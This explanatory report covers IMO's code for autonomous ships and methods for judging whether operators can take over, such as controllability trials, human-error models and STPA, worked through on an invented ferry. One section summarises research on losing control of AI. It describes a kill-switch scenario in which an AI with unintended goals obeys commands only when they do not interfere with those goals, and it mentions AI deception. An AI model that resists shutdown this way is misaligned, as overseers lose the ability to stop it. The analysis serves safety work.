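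Some duties are physical, and the master of a crewless ship has nobody to send to look at a leaking hatch. The committee considered adding rules on how masters may delegate their duties but decided the rules were unnecessary for now. However, IMO does not allow companies to give remote operators duties that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from shore. If a duty requires someone on the ship, the ship needs a crew, and the master must then be on board too.

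This answers the objection well in principle, because it permits an absent master only when people ashore can do everything necessary. It works less well for duties that arise unexpectedly, such as rescuing people at sea. The ship must have a plan that enables the master to help, rescue equipment that works without a crew, room for survivors, and a way for them to talk to the centre. But a master ashore cannot lift an unconscious person out of the water, and a rescue ladder is no use to someone who cannot climb.

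A successful rescue would also put people on the ship, and the Code says that the master should be on board when people are. It would be unreasonable to expect the master to get there immediately, so the drafters probably had planned crews and passengers in mind. An explicit exception for survivors would remove the problem.

### Other objections

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues that the requirement for human oversight seems to contradict the definition of autonomy. Under the definition, equipment must make decisions without human intervention, but the requirement is that people must always be able to intervene, so she doubts that a function can be completely autonomous. She worked from an advanced draft of the code, but the adopted text still contains both the definition and the requirement.

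Autonomy contradicts human control less than it seems to, because software can choose a course without human help even if someone can reject it. The adopted Code also defines autonomy for particular processes and equipment under specified conditions, rather than for a whole ship in every situation. The harder problem is practical: under the Code, people should always be able to take over, but they cannot do this from shore when the link to the ship fails.

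Friedman also points to the minimum safe manning requirement, which she reads as applying to people on board. Under the adopted text, remote operators can fill the required positions, so the document may allow a ship to sail without a crew.

Her other concerns are about the law of the sea. Ships generally have a right of *innocent passage* through another country's coastal waters, but they can lose it if they threaten that country's security. Friedman suggests that an autonomous ship's sensors might unintentionally gather sensitive information, or that its systems might interfere with local communications. The Code covers attacks on the ship's systems more than such effects. In its resolution, IMO urges governments to facilitate the ships' safe operation, but leaves room for additional safety measures in their own jurisdictions. During the negotiations, one country reiterated its right to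 regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

Friedman also asks whether an oil spill caused by an autonomous ship would count as pollution, since UNCLOS defines pollution as something people cause. This problem seems less serious, because the definition includes indirect causes and people still build the ship, fill its tanks and send it to sea.

According to IMO, the committee also heard concerns that many developing countries, as flag States, lack the technical experts and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. Flag States can authorise other organisations to issue the certificates, as they already do for conventional ships. But someone in the government still has to judge whether those organisations do the work well enough, and a goal-based code requires more judgements.

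Other delegates thought the Code did not adequately address communications networks. They wanted an analysis of network capacity, as well as international oversight similar to that for maritime distress communications. Under the Code, each ship should have a good enough connection, but a flag State cannot easily check what will happen when fifty ships in the same strait need to send video at once. The committee left this question to the trial period that follows adoption.

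### The path to a binding code

IMO wants to gather experience with the voluntary Code before making it mandatory. This *experience-building phase* should supply data on how ships and flag States use the Code and where it needs changes. In May 2026, the working group ran out of time to design the phase, so the committee invited proposals for its next session.

That session, the committee's 112th, takes place in December 2026. As of early October, there is no agreed framework for collecting the data. IMO plans for a working group to develop the framework, a reporting template and a data repository, and to decide what its specialist sub-committees should review.

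The different dates in circulation refer to different steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary Code took effect |
| December 2026 | The committee is due to work on the framework for gathering experience |
| 2028 | IMO plans to develop the mandatory code and consider a new SOLAS chapter for it |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code is due to enter into force |

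IMO's announcement gives these dates, and the committee's report confirms the targets of 2030 for adoption and 2032 for entry into force. The *Brief* (2026) from ABS, another classification society, also gives 1 January 2032 as the target, while DNV describes it as the earliest date.

Several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The gap is probably four years because IMO normally brings SOLAS amendments into force every four years, so a code that misses the July 2030 deadline would usually have to wait for the next date. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, though it may revisit that target.

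According to DNV, IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. A slow trial therefore can't delay binding rules indefinitely. But few ships may use the voluntary Code before drafting begins in 2028, and most may never lose every communication link in heavy traffic. IMO could have to write binding rules for such emergencies with little or no experience of them at sea.

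## How controllability is assessed

An authority that approves an autonomous ship has to judge takeovers before they happen. Engineers can test the ship's controls, measure how many people cope with a sudden fault, calculate the probability of human error, or search the design for ways to lose control. A ship can do well on one assessment and badly on another.

Suppose a company wants to run a 15-metre ferry with 40 passengers across a 600-metre harbour channel at 6 knots. Software steers the ferry, and one operator ashore supervises three such ferries. An attendant on board can press an emergency stop but cannot navigate. If the software meets a situation it can't handle, the operator has 40 seconds to take over, and the ferry travels about 120 metres in that time. IMO's code for autonomous ships does not cover passenger ships, so a national authority has to decide what evidence is enough.

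### Testing the controls

The ISO/IEC specification on taking control of AI systems separates verification from validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its purpose in use. ISO/IEC list functional and non-functional tests under verification. A functional test of the ferry would show whether the stop command works, and a non-functional test would show how quickly and reliably it works.

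Designers first have to decide which states a command may lead to. ISO/IEC call each of these the target of a state transition and want engineers to test that the system reaches it. They also define a stable state as one in which the system's parameters stay within a chosen tolerance for a specified time. For example, the ferry might count as stopped only if its speed stays below 0.2 knots for 30 seconds. Without the 30-second requirement, a ferry going from ahead to astern would count as stopped at the moment its speed crossed zero.

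The tests also have to cover everything that can block a command. ISO/IEC distinguish a sufficient condition, which causes a transition by itself, from a necessary one, which must hold but may not be enough. If the ferry accepts a takeover only when the operator is logged in and the ferry is not docking, pressing the button is not sufficient. A test in open water would not reveal that docking blocks the takeover, and the operator might discover it when the ferry is about to hit the quay.

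Six operating states, five commands and four data-link conditions give 120 combinations to test. A computer can test them all overnight and repeat the tests after every repair. It can also measure delays under load. If the ferry usually accepts a takeover in half a second but needs six seconds when all three ferries are sending video, the operator loses 15 percent of the time available.

None of these tests requires an operator to notice a kayak. The specification also contains controllability levels, but a system's level can't show that a particular person will take over in time, because ISO/IEC deliberately don't specify who or what the controller is.

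Evidence about people can come later from *retrospective validation*, which generally means checking a system against records of its actual use. The ferry company could review every takeover in the first six months. It would also have to search the radar records for close encounters in which nobody intervened, because a log of takeovers leaves out the occasions when the operator should have taken over and didn't.

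### What a trial with 20 drivers can show

Car manufacturers use ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, to rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and its controllability. Controllability here means the ability of the driver or other people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time.

| Class | Description | Share of people who can usually avoid harm |
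|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage given |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% but below 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Below 90% |

The controllability class helps determine how rigorously engineers must develop the system. The most severe and frequent hazards get the highest level, D, if they are in class C3, level C if they are in C2, and level B if they are in C1. A manufacturer can therefore justify less demanding development by showing that drivers cope well with a fault.

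For class C2, the standard accepts a trial in which all 20 drivers cope. The trial comes from the European RESPONSE projects, which ran from 1998 to 2008 and produced a code of practice for driver assistance. The code's successor for automated driving, EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), puts controllability under human-vehicle integration, alongside driver monitoring, misuse and driver training.

The statistics are simple. If each driver independently copes with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* drivers cope is *pⁿ*. The lower limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this result would have only a 5 percent chance:

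pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 drivers, this gives 0.861. The standard rounds it down to 85 percent, which is below the 90 percent that defines class C2. Solving for *n* gives the number of trials needed for other limits.

| Trials, all successful | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

According to the standard, a trial large enough to show that at least 99 percent of drivers cope might not be feasible. If one of 20 drivers fails, the lower limit falls to 78 percent, and showing 99 percent with one failure takes 473 trials instead of 299.

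A good design can also fail a small trial. If 95 percent of drivers would cope, the chance that all 20 drivers in a trial do is only 36 percent. A manufacturer whose design fails might reasonably want to try again, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Suppose the true rate is 90 percent and the manufacturer runs the trial up to five times, making changes in between that have no effect. The chance that all 20 drivers cope in at least one trial is then 48 percent. The authority therefore needs the results of every trial, including failed ones.

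The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty operators who each take over the ferry once provide better evidence about operators in general than five who each do it four times, because the five learn from their first attempt and each person's weaknesses can affect all four of their trials. The result applies only to the situation tested, so 20 good responses to a stopped ferry provide very little evidence about how operators would respond to a fire.

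### Why simulator trials may overstate success

Volunteers in a simulator, such as those in the Trondheim ferry experiment, expect something to happen. They are usually rested and have just had instructions. A ferry operator may not have taken over for three months and may be answering a passenger's question when a takeover becomes necessary.

Suppose attentive operators succeed 98 percent of the time and distracted ones 70 percent, and that everyone in the simulator is attentive. A trial with 20 operators has a 67 percent chance of a perfect result. If operators on real watches are distracted 40 percent of the time, their success rate is

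0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.868,

so about one takeover in eight fails. Testing 299 volunteers would not reveal this, because it would only measure the success rate of attentive operators more precisely.

Trials can also underestimate how well operators take over, because some volunteers have never used the console before and may do worse than a trained operator. But researchers can fairly easily add training to a trial, though not months of uneventful supervision.

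Unannounced tests during ordinary work would be more realistic. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons among scans of real luggage to measure how often screeners notice them. The ferry company could run similar tests on days when a qualified skipper is on board to prevent an accident. However, operators would soon learn to be more alert on those days unless a skipper was also on board on many days without a test.

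### Vehicles without a driver

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, so it has no legal force on a ferry. Its controllability percentages are also hard to apply when nobody on board can steer. Rating every event as uncontrollable is cautious, but it gives a vehicle with an excellent back-up system the same rating as one with none.

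*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to supplement controllability. *Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to pass control to a fallback mechanism and reach a minimal-risk condition before a fault becomes dangerous. *Predictability* is how well other people can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they must commit to a response. The paper offers these measures as aids for standards bodies, not as replacements for existing rules. Three of its six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

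Transferability has four classes, from T0, a seamless transfer to fully redundant equipment, to T3, where no fallback is defined or achievable. Shinde and colleagues base the class on the lower confidence limit of the success rate rather than the observed rate. They also require engineers to state the fault, the conditions, the time limit, what counts as a failure and the number of trials. They set no universal percentages because acceptable limits depend on the vehicle, its surroundings and the risk people will tolerate.

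A fallback may be less capable in use than it was designed to be, so Shinde and colleagues compare the designed class with the class that the evidence supports. For example, a ferry might be designed to return to the nearest pier if it loses its main camera, a reliable but limited fallback of class T1. If yachts block the pier on summer weekends, the ferry can only stop in the channel, which is closer to T2. With this one-class difference, the company would have to qualify its claim, test further, or stop running the ferry on summer weekends. A difference of two or more classes makes the claim invalid for those conditions.

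Testing predictability requires a different group of subjects. The company could show kayakers videos of the ferry approaching and ask them, a few seconds before it slows or turns, what it will do. According to Shinde and colleagues, other people need to be able to anticipate the ferry's movements, but it does not have to imitate an average human skipper. Predictability also matters during a takeover, because a kayaker who expects the ferry to stop may paddle in front of it just as the operator takes control and speeds up.

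Transferability avoids the problem of alerted volunteers because the fallback starts automatically, so nobody has to be attentive. But the fallback does not start if the software fails to recognise the kayak.

### Calculating human error

If a trial with hundreds of operators is impractical, engineers can divide the takeover into steps and estimate the chance of an error in each. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2020, Mingyang Zhang and colleagues combined THERP with a Bayesian network to estimate human error when software and people ashore operate a cargo ship together.

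In such a calculation for the ferry, one branch might be that the operator realises a ferry needs help but presses another ferry's takeover button. The three buttons differ only in their labels.

1. The handbook gives a basic probability of 0.003 for choosing the wrong control among similar ones that differ only in their labels.
2. It doubles this figure for a skilled person who follows a fixed procedure under a heavy workload, which gives 0.006.
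3. A supervisor in the same room watches the transfer. The handbook's figure for a person who fails to catch an error in a routine check is 0.1.
4. If the supervisor's mistake is independent of the operator's, the probability that the error goes uncorrected is 0.006 × 0.1 = 0.0006, or about once in 1,700 takeovers.

However, the supervisor sees the same alarms and may believe the operator. When two people's errors are highly dependent, the handbook replaces the second probability *N* with (1 + N)/2. The supervisor then misses the error 55 percent of the time, and the result is 0.0033, or about once in 300 takeovers. Judging the errors to be highly dependent therefore raises the result more than fivefold.

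A Bayesian network can take account of how often the workload is heavy. Suppose the operator is busy with another ferry during a quarter of takeovers and there is no supervisor. The probability of choosing the wrong button is

0.75 × 0.003 + 0.25 × 0.006 = 0.00375.

The company can also use the network to reason backwards from an error to its possible causes. If an operator has pressed the wrong button, there is a 40 percent chance that the operator was busy (0.0015 divided by 0.00375). This helps the company decide whether to improve the buttons or give each operator fewer ferries. In this example, keeping every operator free of other work would reduce the errors by only a fifth, so better buttons seem more promising.

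These figures can look more precise than they are. Swain and Guttmann drew on limited data and a great deal of expert judgement, mainly for people in nuclear power stations. Their standard curve for diagnosing an abnormal event gives a failure probability of 1 after one minute, 0.1 after ten minutes and 0.01 after twenty. Applied directly to the ferry, the curve would mean that no operator understands the problem within 40 seconds. This is too pessimistic for noticing a boat on a screen, since many operators in the Trondheim experiment avoided a collision with less time. It may be much more accurate for a confusing combination of alarms.

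Confirming the calculated error rate would take about 800 takeovers in which nobody presses the wrong button. The models are useful before then because they show which assumptions matter most and which design changes are worth testing. They are weak evidence that a particular risk is low enough.

### Searching for unsafe control

A calculation can include only the errors that somebody has thought of. Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a systematic way to find dangerous situations. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as intended.

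An STPA has four steps. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next, they draw the control structure, including who can command what and what feedback each controller receives. They then check each command for circumstances in which it would be unsafe, and finally trace why those circumstances might arise. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the operator's takeover of the ferry.

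| Unsafe control action | On the ferry |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to give a necessary command | The software has not recognised a kayak, and the operator leaves it in control |
| Someone gives an unnecessary command | The operator takes over during docking and interrupts a safe manoeuvre |
| The command comes at the wrong time | The operator takes over when the ferry can no longer stop before the kayak |
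| The command lasts for the wrong time | The operator returns control to the software before the last kayak has passed |

For the first row, an analyst would look at what the operator believes about the ferry, which STPA calls the controller's *process model*. The operator may assume that the ferry has detected the kayak because it is slowing, when it is slowing for a buoy. The console would therefore need to show what the ferry is slowing for, and a test would check whether operators notice when the object shown is the wrong one. The same reasoning would have been useful on the *McCain*, whose crew had a false process model of the steering.

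The analysis can become very large. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, published a study that applied ISO 26262 and STPA together to an accelerator control system. The study produced 8 safety goals and 260 safety requirements, and the report runs to 465 pages. STPA does not estimate how likely each unsafe action is, so the company cannot tell from the analysis alone which requirements would prevent the most accidents.

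Barrett and colleagues extend STPA to loss of control over AI. They examine each part of a simple control loop, in which a human controls a process containing an AI, and list ways the AI could make that part fail. For example, the AI works much faster than the person, which makes it especially hard to prevent commands that come at the wrong time or last for the wrong duration. An organisation may also depend so heavily on the AI that it becomes reluctant to stop it.

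Barrett and colleagues describe one loss scenario involving a kill switch. The AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its goals. They attribute this scenario to a fault in the human's process model, because the controller wrongly assumes that the AI shares the intended goals. But the switch may also fail when a controller who knows the AI's actual goals presses it. STPA treats this separately, as a command that the system does not carry out properly, and the two cases need different remedies. On the ferry, better information might persuade the operator to press the button sooner, while a button that directly cuts power to the motors would work whatever the software's goals.

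There are good reasons to doubt how far this approach extends to very capable AI. Barrett and colleagues argue that people have already used STPA on systems in which a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, as when a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands. They acknowledge that AI may differ greatly in its speed and its ability to scale up deception. Employees also have separate interests and can report one another, which may not be true of copies of one AI. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method can be used on such systems, but suggest that modelling a system might at least show designers that it is uncontrollable and that they should not build it.

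They also do not claim that STPA finds every hazard or works better than other methods, with which they did not compare it. Their detailed analysis does not cover cases where several AI agents act together, people deliberately undermine control, or human controllers rely on AI themselves. The ferry fits their simple loop only while the operator makes decisions without AI help. If the company adds an AI assistant that recommends when to take over, the analysts have to redraw the control structure.

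### What the ferry would need before approval

The authority could ask for the following evidence. The numbers are examples of what a cautious authority might choose.

| Approach | Evidence before approval | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | A diagram of who controls what, with every unsafe control action linked to a requirement and a test | The analysts may overlook a hazard or misjudge its importance |
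| ISO/IEC tests | Results for all 120 combinations, including frozen software and a failing link, with the slowest response as well as the average | The operator may not notice that a takeover is necessary |
| Trials with people | At least 59 trained operators, each facing one unannounced event late in a watch while supervising all three ferries | Operators may behave differently after months of routine |
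| Human-error model | The source of every probability, and results for both independent and dependent errors | The figures may not apply to operators of ferries |
| Fallback tests | Success rates for each fault, with separate results for fog, darkness and a blocked pier | The software may not detect that it needs the fallback |

Starting with STPA makes sense because it identifies the situations to examine with the other methods. If the analysis shows that kayaks are the main danger, 59 trials with large, easily visible boats would not test that danger.

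The company may want to combine the results for the fallback and the operator. Suppose the fallback succeeds in 99 percent of emergencies and the operator in 86 percent. If their failures are independent, both fail in only 0.14 percent of emergencies. But fog can blind the ferry's cameras and the operator at once. If 5 percent of emergencies happen in fog, and the fallback then fails 15 percent of the time and the operator 60 percent, fog alone makes both fail in 0.45 percent of emergencies. This is more than three times the first estimate, even though the overall success rates can be the same. The authority should therefore ask for separate results in fog or forbid the ferry to sail in it.

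The same evidence can justify different decisions, because the assessment methods do not determine how much risk is acceptable. An authority that compares an autonomous ferry with an ordinary one needs to know how often human skippers have accidents on the same crossing. On a short route with few accidents, that rate may be as uncertain as the estimate for the autonomous ferry.

### What classification societies ask for

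Several classification societies now have rules or guidelines for autonomous ships. They tend to assess individual functions instead of giving a ship a single grade. DNV's AROS notations, which are entries in a ship's class certificate, cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions separately. The notation for each function shows whether it has remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy. The invented ferry might have supervised autonomy for navigation but only remote control for its fire pumps. ABS has separate notations for autonomous functions and remote-control functions.

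Classification societies ask for much of the same material as the approaches above. The owner must describe how the ship will operate, analyse the risks, and show how the ship reaches a safe condition when something fails. Surveyors then check the equipment through documents, tests and trials. DNV also has a competence standard for operators in remote control centres, whom tests of the ship's equipment do not assess.

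A class notation is evidence that a ship's equipment meets technical requirements. It gives less assurance about how often operators will succeed in taking control, since a sea trial usually includes only a few takeovers and everyone knows when they will happen. A surveyor who sees three successful takeovers in three attempts can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is above about 37 percent.

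### When the software changes

All this evidence concerns the ferry as the engineers tested it. If the company installs a new version of the navigation software, it has to decide which results still apply. ISO's road-vehicle standard covers alterations to existing systems, and the International Association of Classification Societies has requirements for managing changes to ships' computer systems.

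Whether earlier test results still apply after a software update depends partly on how the company built the ferry. If a separate device transfers control and the update leaves it unchanged, many tests of the transfer remain valid. Engineers have to repeat them if the new software can send the device different messages or slow down the computer the device runs on. Results for the operators are harder to carry over, because an update can make the ferry harder to supervise without changing the override. Suppose the old version slowed when a boat came within 60 metres and the new one waits until 40. Both may be safe, but operators who expect the earlier response may now take over needlessly. If they then get used to the later response, they may wait too long when the ferry has not detected the boat at all.

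Frequent updates can also prevent evidence from accumulating. If the three ferries together have ten takeovers a month and the company replaces the software monthly, each version has at most ten results. Even if all ten takeovers succeed, they show with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is at least 74 percent. Counting results from earlier versions would improve this figure, but only if the company can justify treating the versions as the same system. A version that runs unchanged for a year could produce 120 results, and if all were successful, the lower bound would rise to about 97.5 percent.

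Engineers can test an update without putting passengers at risk. They can replay recorded crossings, or run the new version on the ferry without giving it control and compare its decisions with those of the old one. Replays are less realistic when the new version makes a different choice, because the recorded boats cannot respond to it. Developers may also gradually adapt the software to a fixed set of recordings, so the authority should keep some that the company has never seen.

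A model that keeps learning in service is a greater problem, because there may be no fixed version to test. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, continuous improvement undermines verification and validation as the system's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. More data does not necessarily make a model safer, because repeated common cases can make it worse at handling rare but important ones. The ferry might learn from 50,000 quiet crossings that small objects it cannot clearly identify are nearly always harmless, and become slower to stop for a swimmer.

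ISO/IEC have separate controllability requirements for continuous learning systems. On the ferry, the simplest solution is to collect data during service but train the model ashore. The company then tests a fixed version, installs it, and keeps the old one in case it has to switch back. The system adapts more slowly, but the authority knows which version it has approved.

Some developers may want the ferry to learn on board, for example to adjust to a new current around a pier. They could restrict learning to a few settings, such as braking strength, with fixed limits and test the ferry at those limits. If the ferry handles well at both the lowest and highest braking settings, engineers still have to check combinations with other settings, but the range of behaviour is limited. This method does not work for a neural network that relearns how to recognise boats, because nobody can list its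 most dangerous versions in advance.
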